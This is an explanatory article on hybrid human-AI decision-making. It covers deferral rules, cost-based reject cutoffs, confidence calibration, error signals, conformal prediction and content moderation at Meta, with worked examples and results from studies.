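# Passing Decisions from AI to Humans Where the AI Is Unreliable: Designs, Rules of Thumb and Their Limits

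## How a machine and a human can divide decisions case by case

In deferral, a machine passes a case to a human, who then decides it. Deferral is used in systems that handle many similar decisions, such as whether a post is hate speech or whether a mole is a melanoma, and that leave most of them to software and the rest to people. Researchers call this hybrid decision-making. The hope is that software can take the cases it handles well, so that a limited number of people can spend their time on the others. Success depends on how the system picks the cases it passes on. It also depends on people deciding those cases better than the software would, which is easy to take for granted.

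### A post in a moderation queue

Meta divides moderation decisions on Facebook and Instagram between software and human reviewers. Suppose someone writes an insulting comment under a friend's photo. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), a machine-learning model first predicts whether the comment breaks one of the company's rules. Separate software then uses that prediction to determine whether to leave the comment up, delete it, demote it or send it to a human review team. Meta's *How review teams work* (November 2024) gives bullying as a typical case for people, because judging it depends heavily on the relationship between those involved. If the comment goes to review, it joins the queue of someone with the right language and subject knowledge, who makes the decision.

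The software between the model and the review team contains a *deferral rule*, which sends each case either to the machine or to a human *reviewer*. Most deferral rules use the machine's *confidence*, a number meant to be the probability that its answer is right. If a model puts the chance of a violation at 0.97, its answer is "violation" with confidence 0.97. At 0.02, its answer is "no violation" with confidence 0.98. At 0.55, its confidence in either answer is low, and a rule that defers low-confidence cases would send this one to a reviewer. Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes how automated systems would remove more content on their own where a violation was extremely likely, which would free reviewers for other work.

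Two kinds of cost come into the choice. *Error cost* is the harm that a wrong decision does in a particular case. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) writes it as C(D, H), the cost of making decision D when H is the truth. The notation is useful because it keeps the two ways of being wrong apart. Deleting a harmless joke and leaving up a credible death threat are both single errors, and nobody would price them the same. *Review cost* is the time, money or delay that a human decision takes, and the same paper charges it as a fixed amount, c<sub>r</sub>, for every case that goes to a person. For any one case, then, the system pays one of two amounts:

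- if the machine keeps the case: C(machine's decision, truth)
- if the machine defers it: C(human's decision, truth) + c<sub>r</sub>

Nobody knows the truth at the moment of choosing, so a deferral rule has to work from estimates of both.

Papers use different terms for handing over a decision. In *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, the broadest survey of the field, Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2026) note that authors use "rejection", "deferral" and "abstention" for policies with the same basic function, switching between two decision-makers. In *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025), "deferral" means handing a question from a small language model to a larger one, and "abstention" means later handing it to a human expert. Other authors use "escalation", which Meta reserves for a reviewer passing a hard post to specialists.

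### Advice and approval

People often confuse deferral with *advice*, in which the human decides every case with the machine's help. For example, a judge may see a computed risk of reoffending before passing sentence. According to *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026), the designer of an advice system allocates information, while the designer of a deferral system allocates the authority to decide. *Human-AI Symbiosis* (Zahedi and Kambhampati, 2021) surveys much of the same subject by asking who makes up for whose weaknesses. In advice the machine complements the human, while in deferral it is mostly the human who complements the machine.

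The distinction matters because advice works only if people take the good advice and ignore the bad. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) points out that an expert under time pressure who keeps having to reconcile contradictory recommendations may stop reading them, a problem that methods for the deferral setting don't have to solve. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of experiments, warns that people may rely on the machine more when they find a task hard, so results from such tasks may not carry over to ones where people do better than the machine.

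*Approval* means that the machine answers every case and a human approves or overrules each answer. Punzi and colleagues call this human oversight and consider it the simplest and most widely used form of hybrid system. However, someone has to review every case, and people are usually the bottleneck. Reviewers can also miss errors. Their survey describes a pilot study in which legal experts with a faulty machine assistant used its recommendations in their decisions even when the recommendations were based on irrelevant or random factors. Deferral partly addresses this by directing human attention to fewer cases, where it should be more useful.

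Real systems mix the three. A reviewer who sees the machine's proposed answer next to a deferred case is also getting advice. *Should I stay or should I show?* summarises work by Ma and colleagues (2023), who built a mixed system deliberately. They estimated how likely the person was to be right on each case and compared that with the machine's confidence. When the person seemed more likely to be right, the system withheld the machine's recommendation or showed it only after the person had made an independent judgement.

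### Hard for the machine, hard for the person

A case that is hard for the machine may also be hard for a person, so deferring well takes more than spotting the machine's mistakes. The table illustrates this with 100 cases, using percentages from a 2026 paper by Shi, Christ and colleagues, rounded to whole cases. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* put 3,957 questions to people and language models, on topics such as factual claims, unsafe plans by AI agents and deception. The machine in the table is Sonnet, one of Anthropic's Claude models, and the human answer is the most common one among three online raters.

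| | Human right | Human wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Machine right** | 50 | 15 | 65 |
| **Machine wrong** | 13 | 22 | 35 |
| **Total** | 63 | 37 | 100 |

Deferring one of the 50 cases that both get right uses up a reviewer's time and changes nothing. The same goes for the 22 that both get wrong. Accuracy moves only in the other two cells, where one of them is right and the other isn't:

correct answers = 65 + (deferred cases that only the human gets right) − (deferred cases that only the machine gets right)

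A perfect deferral rule would defer 13 cases and reach 78. Deferring every case would give 63, a little worse than deferring none.

A flawless alarm for machine errors, one that goes off on all 35 of the machine's mistakes and never otherwise, would also get the system to 78 correct answers, but 22 of the 35 reviews would produce no correction. Across the full set, people were right on about 37% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong and about 76% of those it got right, so questions that are hard for the machine tend to be hard for people too. The machine's confidence, however good, only helps predict whether the machine is right (the rows of the table), and a deferral rule also has to take into account whether the person is likely to be right (the columns). Punzi and colleagues make the same criticism of systems that call for help on difficult cases without accounting for who finds them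 difficult, since the expert may struggle as well and conclude that the system is not much use.

A combined system has to beat the *better single source*, meaning the machine alone or the humans alone, whichever is more accurate. In the table that is the machine, with 65. *Complementarity* means that a human and a machine together outperform the better single source. The largest possible gain is the smaller of the two cells where only one of them is right, which is 13 in this example. This is because a perfect rule fails only on the cases that both get wrong, while the better single source also fails on the cases that only the other gets right. If either cell is empty, so that one party is right wherever the other is, no deferral rule can improve on using the stronger party alone.

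A party that is much weaker overall can still have something to add. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. The model got 68.9% of the questions right and their human raters 49.9%, yet on 8.9% of the questions the humans were right and the model was wrong. How much the humans can add depends largely on the kind of question. On one set of reasoning problems they scored 29.7% against the model's 61.6%, while on a set about detecting deception the two were about even, at 83.3% for the humans and 81.7% for the model (a difference of one question in 60). Shi and colleagues likewise found a relatively large share of questions that only the humans got right in their deception tasks, but the reverse in their tasks on bias and fairness.

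Shi and colleagues paired Sonnet with Google's Gemini to test whether a second model could correct errors as well as a person. The two models' errors correlated at 0.60, compared with 0.41 for a human and a model. Always choosing the better of the two answers would have given 74.9% accuracy with two models and 78% to 79% with a human and a model. The people were no more accurate than the models, but they were more useful as partners because their errors overlapped less with a model's.

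These figures may not apply to other settings. Shi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%, since there is little to gain from combining human and machine judgments when the machine is nearly always right. In an ordinary moderation queue, where most posts are plainly fine, the "both right" cell would presumably be far larger and the other three much smaller. The raters also came from an online work platform, and specialists' results might be quite different. The figures could also change once a deferral rule is in use. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) argues that such a rule can change how accurate reviewers are, because it changes the mix of cases they see.

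A dispute at Meta shows why the table matters outside the laboratory. The company has been moving work from reviewers to newer AI systems. *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* (2026) says people will keep making the highest-risk decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. Language models had replaced about half of the year's requests for human review by June 2026, according to a Financial Times report summarised by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员* (2026). By November, employees were complaining to the Guardian that the systems miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations. Dupré (2026) reports both positions in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*,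 and both can be true. Meta's averages compare the totals at the edge of the table, while the employees are describing cases that only a human gets right. There can be many such cases even when the machine is better overall.

### From a list of 1951 to learned deferral

The question of what to leave to people is older than machine learning. *Human engineering for an effective air-navigation and traffic-control system*, a 1951 US National Research Council report edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts, listed what people do better than machines and what machines do better than people. Engineers have often read this list as advice to automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to the operator. Such a list assigns whole functions once, during design, whereas deferral divides a single function between machine and human case by case.

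The case-by-case idea came from pattern recognition, where a program could decline to classify an input it could not classify reliably. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for declining and how the error rate relates to the rejection rate. This analysis of the "reject option" does not consider what happens to a rejected input or how well a human would handle it.

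Systems for crowd work, in which many people do small paid or volunteer tasks online, began to model the human workers, taking into account both the effort and the error rate of their judgements. CrowdSynth, which Kamar, Hacker and Horvitz presented in 2012, handled tasks in which several workers judge the same item and the system tries to find the correct answer. As Zahedi and Kambhampati describe it, CrowdSynth combined machine learning with a planning method that guided how much human effort each item received. It learned about the task and the workers' abilities from their answers. Its successor, CrowdExplorer, did this without an accurate model to start from.

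*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) introduced learned deferral, in which a system trains its deferral rule on data about where the machine and the human each go wrong. Madras and colleagues showed that the older reject option is a special case in which every deferral costs the same, no matter who receives it or how good that person is at the task. When the cost depends on the human's likely mistakes, the calculation also uses the columns of the table. They also trained the predictor and the deferral rule together. Later researchers developed training objectives that provably aim at the best combined system, or extended the choice from one expert to many, as in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025).

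The approach has since become one of the most widely studied in hybrid decision-making. Punzi and colleagues selected 63 papers on learned deferral and 37 on the reject option for their survey. Nearly all of this work concerns classifiers, programs that choose from a fixed set of labels. Punzi and colleagues discuss language models only briefly, on the grounds that these are too unpredictable for high-stakes decisions, but by 2026 companies such as Meta were already giving language models the reviewers' work.

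## When deferring a case lowers the expected cost

The correct answer is unknown when a case comes in, so the standard way to choose between keeping and deferring it is to compare *expected costs*, meaning the average cost of each option over many cases with the same odds. The algebra is short, but the result depends a good deal on what one assumes about the reviewer.

### A reviewer who is never wrong

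Let p be the machine's chance of being right on a case, L the error cost and r the review cost. Suppose that correct decisions cost nothing and that the reviewer never makes a mistake. The expected costs are then:

- if the machine keeps the case: (1 − p) × L
- if the machine defers it: r

Deferring is cheaper when r is less than (1 − p) × L. Rearranging gives the rule:

defer when p < 1 − r/L

If a review costs $2 and an error costs $40, r/L is 0.05 and the cutoff is 95%. When the machine's chance of being right, p, is 97%, its expected error cost is $1.20, which is less than the price of a review, so it should keep the case. At 90%, the expected error cost is $4, so it should defer. The cutoff depends only on the ratio of the two prices, so it would be the same for a $200 review and a $4,000 error. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out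 that the machine doesn't need to know p exactly, only whether it is above or below the cutoff. With a 95% cutoff, it keeps the case whether p is 96% or 99%.

This is Chow's reject rule. Chow derived it in 1957 at the Burroughs Corporation for machines that read characters printed in magnetic ink on business documents such as cheques. The 1957 paper assigns a cost to each of three outcomes, with w<sub>c</sub> for a correct reading, w<sub>r</sub> for a rejection and w<sub>m</sub> for a misreading. The machine should reject a character when the probability of its best guess is below (w<sub>m</sub> − w<sub>r</sub>)/(w<sub>m</sub> − w<sub>c</sub>). When w<sub>c</sub> is zero, this threshold is 1 − r/L. Agrawala (1977) reprints the paper in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, along with Chow's better-known paper from 1970.

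The longer formula is useful when right answers have a value of their own. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scores language models on deciding whether to answer a question or refuse. A right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong one loses L<sub>i</sub> points, a penalty that is set separately for each question. Refusing a question that has an answer loses C<sub>R</sub> points, because the user then has to get help elsewhere. The best policy for such a question is to answer when p is at least (L<sub>i</sub> − C<sub>R</sub>)/(1 + L<sub>i</sub>), which is Chow's 1957 cutoff with w<sub>c</sub> set to −1. If a refusal loses 2 points, the model should answer when it is at least 50% confident if an error loses 5 points, and at least 93% confident if an error loses 40.

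### A reviewer who can be wrong

Now let the reviewer be right with probability q. Deferring no longer removes the risk of an error, so its expected cost is r + (1 − q) × L. Comparing this with (1 − p) × L gives:

defer when q − p > r/L

Deferring a case lowers the expected cost only if the reviewer is more likely than the machine to be right, by enough to cover the price of the review. The rule is therefore to defer when p < q − r/L. With the same prices as before, a reviewer who is right 92% of the time lowers the cutoff for p from 95% to 87%.

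Suppose a mistake costs $40, a human review costs $2, and the reviewer is wrong 8% of the time. If the machine has a 90% chance of being right on a case, letting it decide costs $4 on average. Deferring the case costs $5.20 on average, made up of $2 for the review and $3.20 for the reviewer's possible mistake. A designer who assumed a perfect reviewer would expect deferring to cost only $2, and would lose an average of $1.20 by deferring each such case. If the reviewer were right only 85% of the time, deferring would cost more than letting the machine decide even if the review were free.

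Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues prove in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) that this rule is optimal when one model can pass a case to a second, more expensive model. The proof doesn't require the second decision-maker to be a machine. According to *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022), when there are several experts and no review cost, the rule simplifies to following whoever is most likely to be right, machine or expert.

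If q is the same for every case, a fallible reviewer is equivalent to a perfect one who charges more. In the example, the effective fee is $5.20, so the confidence cutoff is again 1 − 5.20/40 = 87%. A system then needs only this cutoff to decide which cases to defer, as long as the machine's confidence is accurate.

Usually, though, q varies from case to case. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that a cutoff on p can still work as well as the full rule if ranking the cases by p gives the same order as ranking them by p − q. Shi and colleagues describe human raters who may come close to meeting this condition. They were right much more often where Sonnet was right (76%) than where it was wrong (37%). If their accuracy depended only on whether Sonnet was right, q would be 0.76p + 0.37(1 − p), and at the example's prices deferring would lower the expected cost only when p was below about 52%. Using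 the raters' average accuracy of 63% for every question would put the cutoff at 58%, which is too high because the raters do worse than their average on the questions where the machine is least likely to be right.

A confidence cutoff fails when ranking cases by the machine's confidence doesn't match ranking them by the benefit of deferring. Suppose the machine has an 80% chance of being right about a post in regional slang that the reviewer speaks fluently (q = 95%), and a 60% chance of being right about a medical claim on which the reviewer does little better than guess (q = 55%). Deferring the slang post saves $4 on average, and deferring the medical claim loses $4. Any confidence cutoff that defers the slang post will also defer the medical claim. Jitkrittum and colleagues call a second decision-maker like this reviewer a specialist. They describe a similar problem with noisy labels,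 where some cases have answers so arbitrary that no one can do better than chance. The machine's confidence on these cases is low, so a cutoff defers them and money is spent on reviews that can't help.

The rule also changes when the machine is partway through a long task. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, studies a small language model that can hand its work to a stronger model at any point while writing an answer. Handing over early saves the cost of finishing the answer, so the cutoff becomes q − r/L plus the cost of the remaining work divided by L. This formula ignores the possibility that a few more steps might reveal whether the answer is going well. In Shaikh's simulation, a policy using the formula handed over 68% of tasks, most of them at the first step, and got 93.4% right. A policy that also accounted for the value of waiting handed over 40%, got 96.0% right and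 spent less. The simulation illustrates the mathematics, but real models may not produce such informative signals along the way.

### Two kinds of error with different costs

So far, all errors have counted equally. Chow's 1957 paper allows a separate weight for each confusion, because reading a four as an asterisk, for example, may be less serious than reading it as a nine. The rule reduces to the single cutoff when all the weights are equal.

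With two possible truths, the calculation needs the probability of each one. Take a post that breaks the rules with probability v. Let B be the cost of leaving up a post that breaks them and A the cost of deleting one that doesn't. Leaving the post up has an expected cost of vB, and deleting it has an expected cost of (1 − v)A. If the machine keeps the case, it should take whichever action is cheaper. The reviewer may also make either mistake. Let m be the reviewer's chance of missing a violation and f the chance of deleting a harmless post. The rule is then:

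defer when min{vB, (1 − v)A} > r + vmB + (1 − v)fA

The left side is the expected loss of the machine's best action, and the right side is the review cost plus the reviewer's expected loss. In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) state the rule for any number of labels and any assignment of losses to errors. The machine should defer when its expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least the cost of consulting the expert.

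The table applies the formula to invented costs. Leaving up a violation costs $90, deleting a harmless post costs $10 and a review costs $2. The reviewer misses 10% of violations and deletes 5% of harmless posts.

| Chance of a violation | Leave up | Delete | Defer | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1.80 | $9.80 | $2.67 | Leave up |
| 15% | $13.50 | $8.50 | $3.78 | Defer |
| 50% | $45.00 | $5.00 | $6.75 | Delete |
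| 90% | $81.00 | $1.00 | $10.15 | Delete |

At 15%, deleting the post would cost less than leaving it up, even though it is probably harmless. A deferral rule should therefore compare the cost of deferring with the $8.50 cost of deletion. At 50%, deferring costs more than the $5 cost of deletion, because a reviewer would miss some violations at $90 each. A confidence cutoff would still defer this post before any other, because the two answers are equally likely.

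The machine now has two cutoffs instead of one. It should leave the post up when the chance of a violation is below about 3%, delete it above about 41% and defer in between. With a perfect reviewer, the deferral range would run from about 2% to 80%, so modest human error rates halve it. The table assumes that reviewers miss the same share of violations at every level of v. In practice they would probably miss fewer of the blatant ones, which would make deferral at 90% less costly than the table shows. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a family of methods that set two such cutoffs directly, by searching for the pair with the lowest total cost on past data.

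### When the machine's confidence is biased

All these formulas use the machine's true chance of being right, but a real system has only its confidence, which may be too high or too low. Suppose the confidence is always six points too high. A system that applies the 87% cutoff to reported confidence then has a true cutoff of 81%, and it keeps cases with a true chance between 81% and 87% that it should defer. The mistake costs the most at 81%, where it wastes $2.40 per case (6% of $40). If the confidence is six points too low, the system defers cases with a true chance between 87% and 93% that it should keep, and again wastes up to $2.40 on each.

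If reported confidence equals p + b, the correct cutoff for it is q − r/L + b. Shaikh proves that when the bias varies, the average extra cost per case at the break-even cutoff is at most L times the average size of the error in p. The actual extra cost is often much smaller, because an error in p adds cost only if it moves the case across the cutoff.

The designer can easily correct a constant bias by moving the cutoff, in this example to 93%. This also works for any distortion that leaves the cases in the right order, but the designer then has to find the cutoff from cases with known answers, because the prices alone no longer determine it. If the bias differs between types of case, one cutoff can't correct it. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule stops giving the best trade-off once the probability estimates contain errors,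 and proposes a separate cutoff for each class. According to Mao's *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025), Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri argued more broadly in 2016 that abstaining based on confidence is generally suboptimal unless the trained model is already the best possible classifier.

No cutoff helps with errors that look exactly like correct answers. Shaikh's simulation tested this by giving some of the tasks that the small model would fail the same signals as tasks it would complete. As the share of failures with these misleading signals rose from zero to 30%, overall accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The proportion of tasks handed over also fell, from 47% to 37%, so anyone monitoring the system by its deferral rate would have seen an apparent improvement.

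### Coverage and selective risk

The cost rule deals with one case at a time. Researchers use two measures to describe a deferral rule's effect across many cases, which *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) defines for language models. *Coverage* is the share of cases that the machine keeps, and *selective risk* is its error rate on those cases. If the machine keeps 80 of 100 cases and gets 4 of those 80 wrong, coverage is 80% and selective risk is 5%.

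Lowering the confidence cutoff raises coverage and usually raises selective risk as well. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every cutoff gives the *risk–coverage curve*. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which applies the method to identifying molecules, uses random deferral as a baseline. Random deferral leaves the error rate on the remaining cases unchanged on average, so its curve is a flat line. The further a signal's curve falls below that line, the better the signal is at picking out errors. A common summary is the area under the curve (AURC), the average selective risk over all levels of coverage.

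The curve depends only on how confidence ranks the cases, and a study of cervical screening shows how much this ranking can matter. In *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, Albzour and Lam (2026) trained two image classifiers on 917 pictures of single cells and compared the better one with an average of the two. They found no statistically significant difference in accuracy. But when cases were taken in order of confidence, the better single model could keep only 18.3% of them before making its first error, while the average could keep 72.8%. The average also had about half the AURC. Its calibration was slightly worse, so its confidence was better for ranking cases but less reliable as a probability in a cost formula.

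A clinic couldn't safely switch off review at the 72.8% level. Albzour and Lam located the first error using the correct answers, which a working system wouldn't have. Their dataset also consists mostly of abnormal cells, whereas most slides in a screening programme are normal.

In 1970, Chow connected this kind of curve to the cost rule by plotting the error rate over all cases, including rejected ones, against the share rejected. If the probabilities are exact, the slope of the curve at any point equals the rejection cutoff there, expressed as r/L. At $2 per review and $40 per error, a system with a perfect reviewer should therefore keep deferring until it takes 20 more reviews to prevent one more error, because those reviews cost as much as the error.

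The curve also flattens, because the early reviews catch the most errors. Chow worked out the case of two equally common classes whose measurements follow overlapping bell curves. If the centres are two standard deviations apart, the formulas reprinted by Agrawala give an error rate of 15.9% with no deferral. Deferring the least certain third of cases lowers it to 4.5%. Deferring another third lowers it by only 3.8 points, to 0.7%. At $2 per review and $40 per error, the total cost is lowest at about that point. It comes to about $162 per 100 cases, compared with $635 for deferring nothing and $200 for deferring everything.

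Risk–coverage curves leave out what happens to deferred cases and how serious each error is, both of which the cost rule includes. To account for the deferred cases, Jitkrittum and colleagues plot the error rate of the whole system, including the second decision-maker's mistakes, against the share of cases deferred. Lei and colleagues prove that two systems can have the same accuracy and rank their answers in the same way, yet differ in cost because their errors fall on different questions. There is a hint of the same problem in the cervical study, where, with no deferral, the averaged model missed 14 abnormal cells and the single model missed 10. In screening, a missed abnormality is usually more serious than a false alarm, but AURC counts them the same.

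### What the full rule needs

A system that follows the full rule needs four quantities for each case. The effects below are for the running example, which has a cutoff of 87%.

- **p, the machine's chance of being right.** If reported confidence is one point too high, the cutoff is in effect one point too low. With two kinds of error, the system needs the probability of each possible truth.
- **q, the reviewer's chance of being right on the same case.** Each point of q moves the cutoff by a point. Someone has to estimate it from the reviewer's past decisions, and with two kinds of error there are two rates to estimate.
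- **r, the review cost.** Each extra dollar lowers the cutoff by 2.5 points. The cost includes any harm from delay, so it can change with the length of the queue.
- **L, the error cost.** If an error costs $10 instead of $40, the cutoff drops to 72%. If it costs $400, the cutoff rises to 91.5%. With two kinds of error, each needs its own price.

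## Signals that a machine's answer may be wrong

The cost rule depends on p, the machine's chance of being right on the current case. Nobody can observe p directly, so designers estimate it from a *signal*, a value that the system can compute when the case arrives and that tends to differ between right and wrong answers. Signals can come from the machine's answer, the input or the model's internal workings.

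### Calibration and discrimination

A signal can be good in two separate ways. *Calibration* means that confidence matches the actual rate of correct answers, so the machine is right in 80% of the cases where its confidence is 80%. *Discrimination* is how well the signal separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A signal with no information scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

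The table compares three invented systems, each of which gets 80 of 100 cases right.

| System | Confidence | Calibrated? | AUROC | Errors among the 40 least confident cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on every case | Yes | 0.50 | 8 (picking at random) |
| B | 95% on 60 cases (57 right), 57.5% on 40 cases (23 right) | Yes | 0.78 | 17 |
| C | 99% on the 80 right answers, 98% on the 20 wrong ones | No | 1.00 | 20 |

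System A is perfectly calibrated but useless for deferral, because it gives every case the same confidence and any cutoff therefore keeps or defers them all. System C is badly overconfident, yet a cutoff of 98.5% would defer all of its mistakes and nothing else. A designer can correct C's confidence using cases with known answers, but the same correction wouldn't help A, because its cases would still have equal confidence. It therefore makes sense to choose a signal for its discrimination and calibrate it afterwards.

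### Class probabilities and stated confidence

A classifier computes a score for each label and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A language model does the same for every word or word fragment it might write next, so it can be used as a classifier. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) had language models moderate content by replying with a single digit: 0 for "no", 1 for "yes", 2 for too little evidence and 3 for an unclear rule. They then read off the probability of each digit.

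Three common measures turn those probabilities into one number. Suppose "yes" gets 0.90, "no" 0.08 and "too little evidence" 0.02. The largest probability is 0.90, and the margin between the top two is 0.82. The *entropy*, −Σ p<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>i</sub>, measures how spread out the probabilities are and is 0.54 bits here. If the probabilities were 0.50, 0.48 and 0.02, the three measures would be 0.50, 0.02 and 1.12 bits. With only two labels, all three rank cases by uncertainty in the same order. In the tests by Bachar and colleagues, the three measures performed almost identically, presumably because nearly all the probability fell on "yes" and "no".

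Class probabilities take almost no computation, but they must add up to 1 across the available labels, so a post in a language the model barely handles still gets a label, sometimes with a high probability. In free text, the model assigns a probability to each specific wording, so a correct answer that can be phrased in twenty ways may get a low probability for any one of them. Written reasoning can also distort the probabilities. When Bachar and colleagues had models write three reasoning steps before the label, confidence rose and calibration got worse, so they dropped the reasoning steps.

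An even simpler signal is *stated confidence*, a number from 0 to 100 that the prompt tells the model to add to its answer. This works even when the provider hides the probabilities. Bachar and colleagues cite earlier studies that found such numbers poorly calibrated and sensitive to the wording of the prompt. The numbers are also coarse. In their system, they are rounded to the nearest five, so many cases tie and a cutoff can't separate them. On some tasks, such as spotting deception, a model's confidence may be barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

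### Agreement among samples and among models

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. *Sample agreement* is the share of repeated answers that match the most common one. If seven of ten samples give the same answer, agreement is 70%. Ten samples give only a rough estimate, since another ten might easily give six or eight matches. They also cost ten times as much as one. Bachar and colleagues left out such methods because of the expense at the scale of a moderation system.

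Counting matches is harder with free text, where "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. *Semantic entropy*, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed in 2023, groups the samples by meaning before measuring their spread. A language model compares the answers in pairs and puts two in the same cluster if each implies the other. Suppose ten samples are all worded differently, but eight mean Paris and two mean Lyon. The entropy over wordings is 3.3 bits, the maximum for ten samples, while the entropy over meanings is only 0.7 bits. This test for sameness can be too strict. "1912" implies "the 1910s" but not the reverse, so the two would form separate clusters even if either would satisfy the person asking. A long answer also contains many claims, some of which may stay the same across samples while others change.

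Both methods miss an error that the model repeats every time. Asking a second model may help, if it doesn't make the same mistake. Suppose two models each get 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions right, and the system defers whenever they disagree. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 68% of the questions and be wrong on 5.9% of those. But if their errors were as strongly correlated as those of Sonnet and Gemini (0.60), they would agree on 87% of the questions and be wrong on 15.6% of those, not much better than one model's 20% error rate.

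### Unfamiliar inputs and internal activations

An "out-of-distribution" detector flags unfamiliar inputs by measuring how far each one lies from the training data, without using the model's answer. In a typical version, a model converts each input into a list of numbers, and the detector computes the distance from that list to those of the nearest training examples. The designer might have it flag any input whose distance is greater than that of 95% of ordinary inputs. This can catch a new kind of image even when the classifier labels it with high confidence.

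An input's distance from the training data doesn't always show whether the model will make an error, since a model may handle an unusual post correctly and get a very ordinary one wrong. Adding the word "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning while hardly changing its distance from the training data. For large language models, the training data are also vast and usually secret, so the designer has nothing to measure the distance from.

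A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the answer is right. The designer fits the weights on answers already marked right or wrong. A probe can pick up information that doesn't reach the model's output, and it needs only one run of the model. But it requires access to the activations, which commercial providers rarely offer, and it must be retrained whenever the model changes. A probe trained on history questions may also have learned which topics are hard instead of how to recognize errors, in which case it won't work on law questions.

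### Prediction sets with a guarantee

*Conformal prediction* outputs a set of labels instead of a single one, with a guaranteed minimum chance that the set contains the correct label. It can start from almost any signal. The designer chooses a permitted miss rate, say 10%, and proceeds as follows:

1. Take 99 cases with known answers that played no part in training the model.
2. Score each case as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label, so a high score means a bad miss.
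3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. With n cases and a permitted miss rate α, this is number (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new case, include every label whose score would be no higher than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.85, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.15. A post with label probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 gets one label, so the machine decides the case. A post with probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 gets both labels, so the system passes it to a human.

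The guarantee has a short proof. If the new case is *exchangeable* with the 99 old ones, every ordering of the 100 cases is equally likely, as when all are drawn at random from the same stream. Ignoring ties, the new case's score is therefore equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The proof doesn't require the model to be accurate or its probabilities to be calibrated, though a poor model produces more sets with several labels.

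The 90% guarantee covers all cases together, but deferral depends on the error rate among the cases the machine keeps. Suppose the sets for 200 of 1,000 posts contain both labels, and the machine keeps the other 800, whose sets contain one. A set with both labels always includes the right one, so all 100 misses that the guarantee allows can fall among the 800, an error rate of 12.5%. The guarantee also averages over types of case. If 90% of posts are in English and their sets contain the right label 95% of the time, the guarantee still holds when sets for posts in other languages contain it only 45% of the time.

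Exchangeability fails when the stream of cases changes, for instance because users invent new slang or the company rewrites a rule. A deferral system can also break it without any outside change, because reviewers provide correct labels mainly for the deferred cases. Those cases are harder than the rest, so a threshold computed from them won't fit the whole stream. The designer needs labels for a random sample of all cases, including ones the machine would have kept.

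### A second model that predicts the first one's errors

Since the signals fail in different places, it's natural to combine them. Bachar and colleagues, several of whom work for the Los Angeles company Zefr, trained a second model to predict whether a language model's moderation decision is right. It uses three groups of features:

- 19 summaries of the class probabilities, including the largest probability, the margin and the entropy
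- the model's stated confidence, both as a number and as one of five bands from "very low" to "very high"
- two yes-or-no indicators for the answers "too little evidence" and "unclear rule"

The second model is a ridge regression, a weighted sum of the features fitted with a penalty that keeps the weights small. The penalty helps because many of the features measure nearly the same thing. A calibration step then converts the sum into a probability.

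They tested it on two datasets. One contains 1,680 English texts that OpenAI had labelled for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The other has 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, labelled for violent content, for drugs, alcohol and tobacco, and for children's content. They trained the error predictor on about 3,500 decisions for text and 800 for video, and compared it with each of the three simple summaries of class probability. The table gives AUROC for the seven language models tested on both datasets.

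| Language model | Text: best single signal | Text: error predictor | Video: best single signal | Video: error predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.836 | 0.935 | 0.840 | 0.887 |
| GPT-4o | 0.905 | 0.906 | 0.850 | 0.844 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.911 | 0.917 | 0.849 | 0.842 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.822 | 0.876 | 0.752 | 0.683 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.857 | 0.898 | 0.674 | 0.694 |
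| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.828 | 0.863 | 0.625 | 0.664 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.900 | 0.921 | 0.743 | 0.738 |

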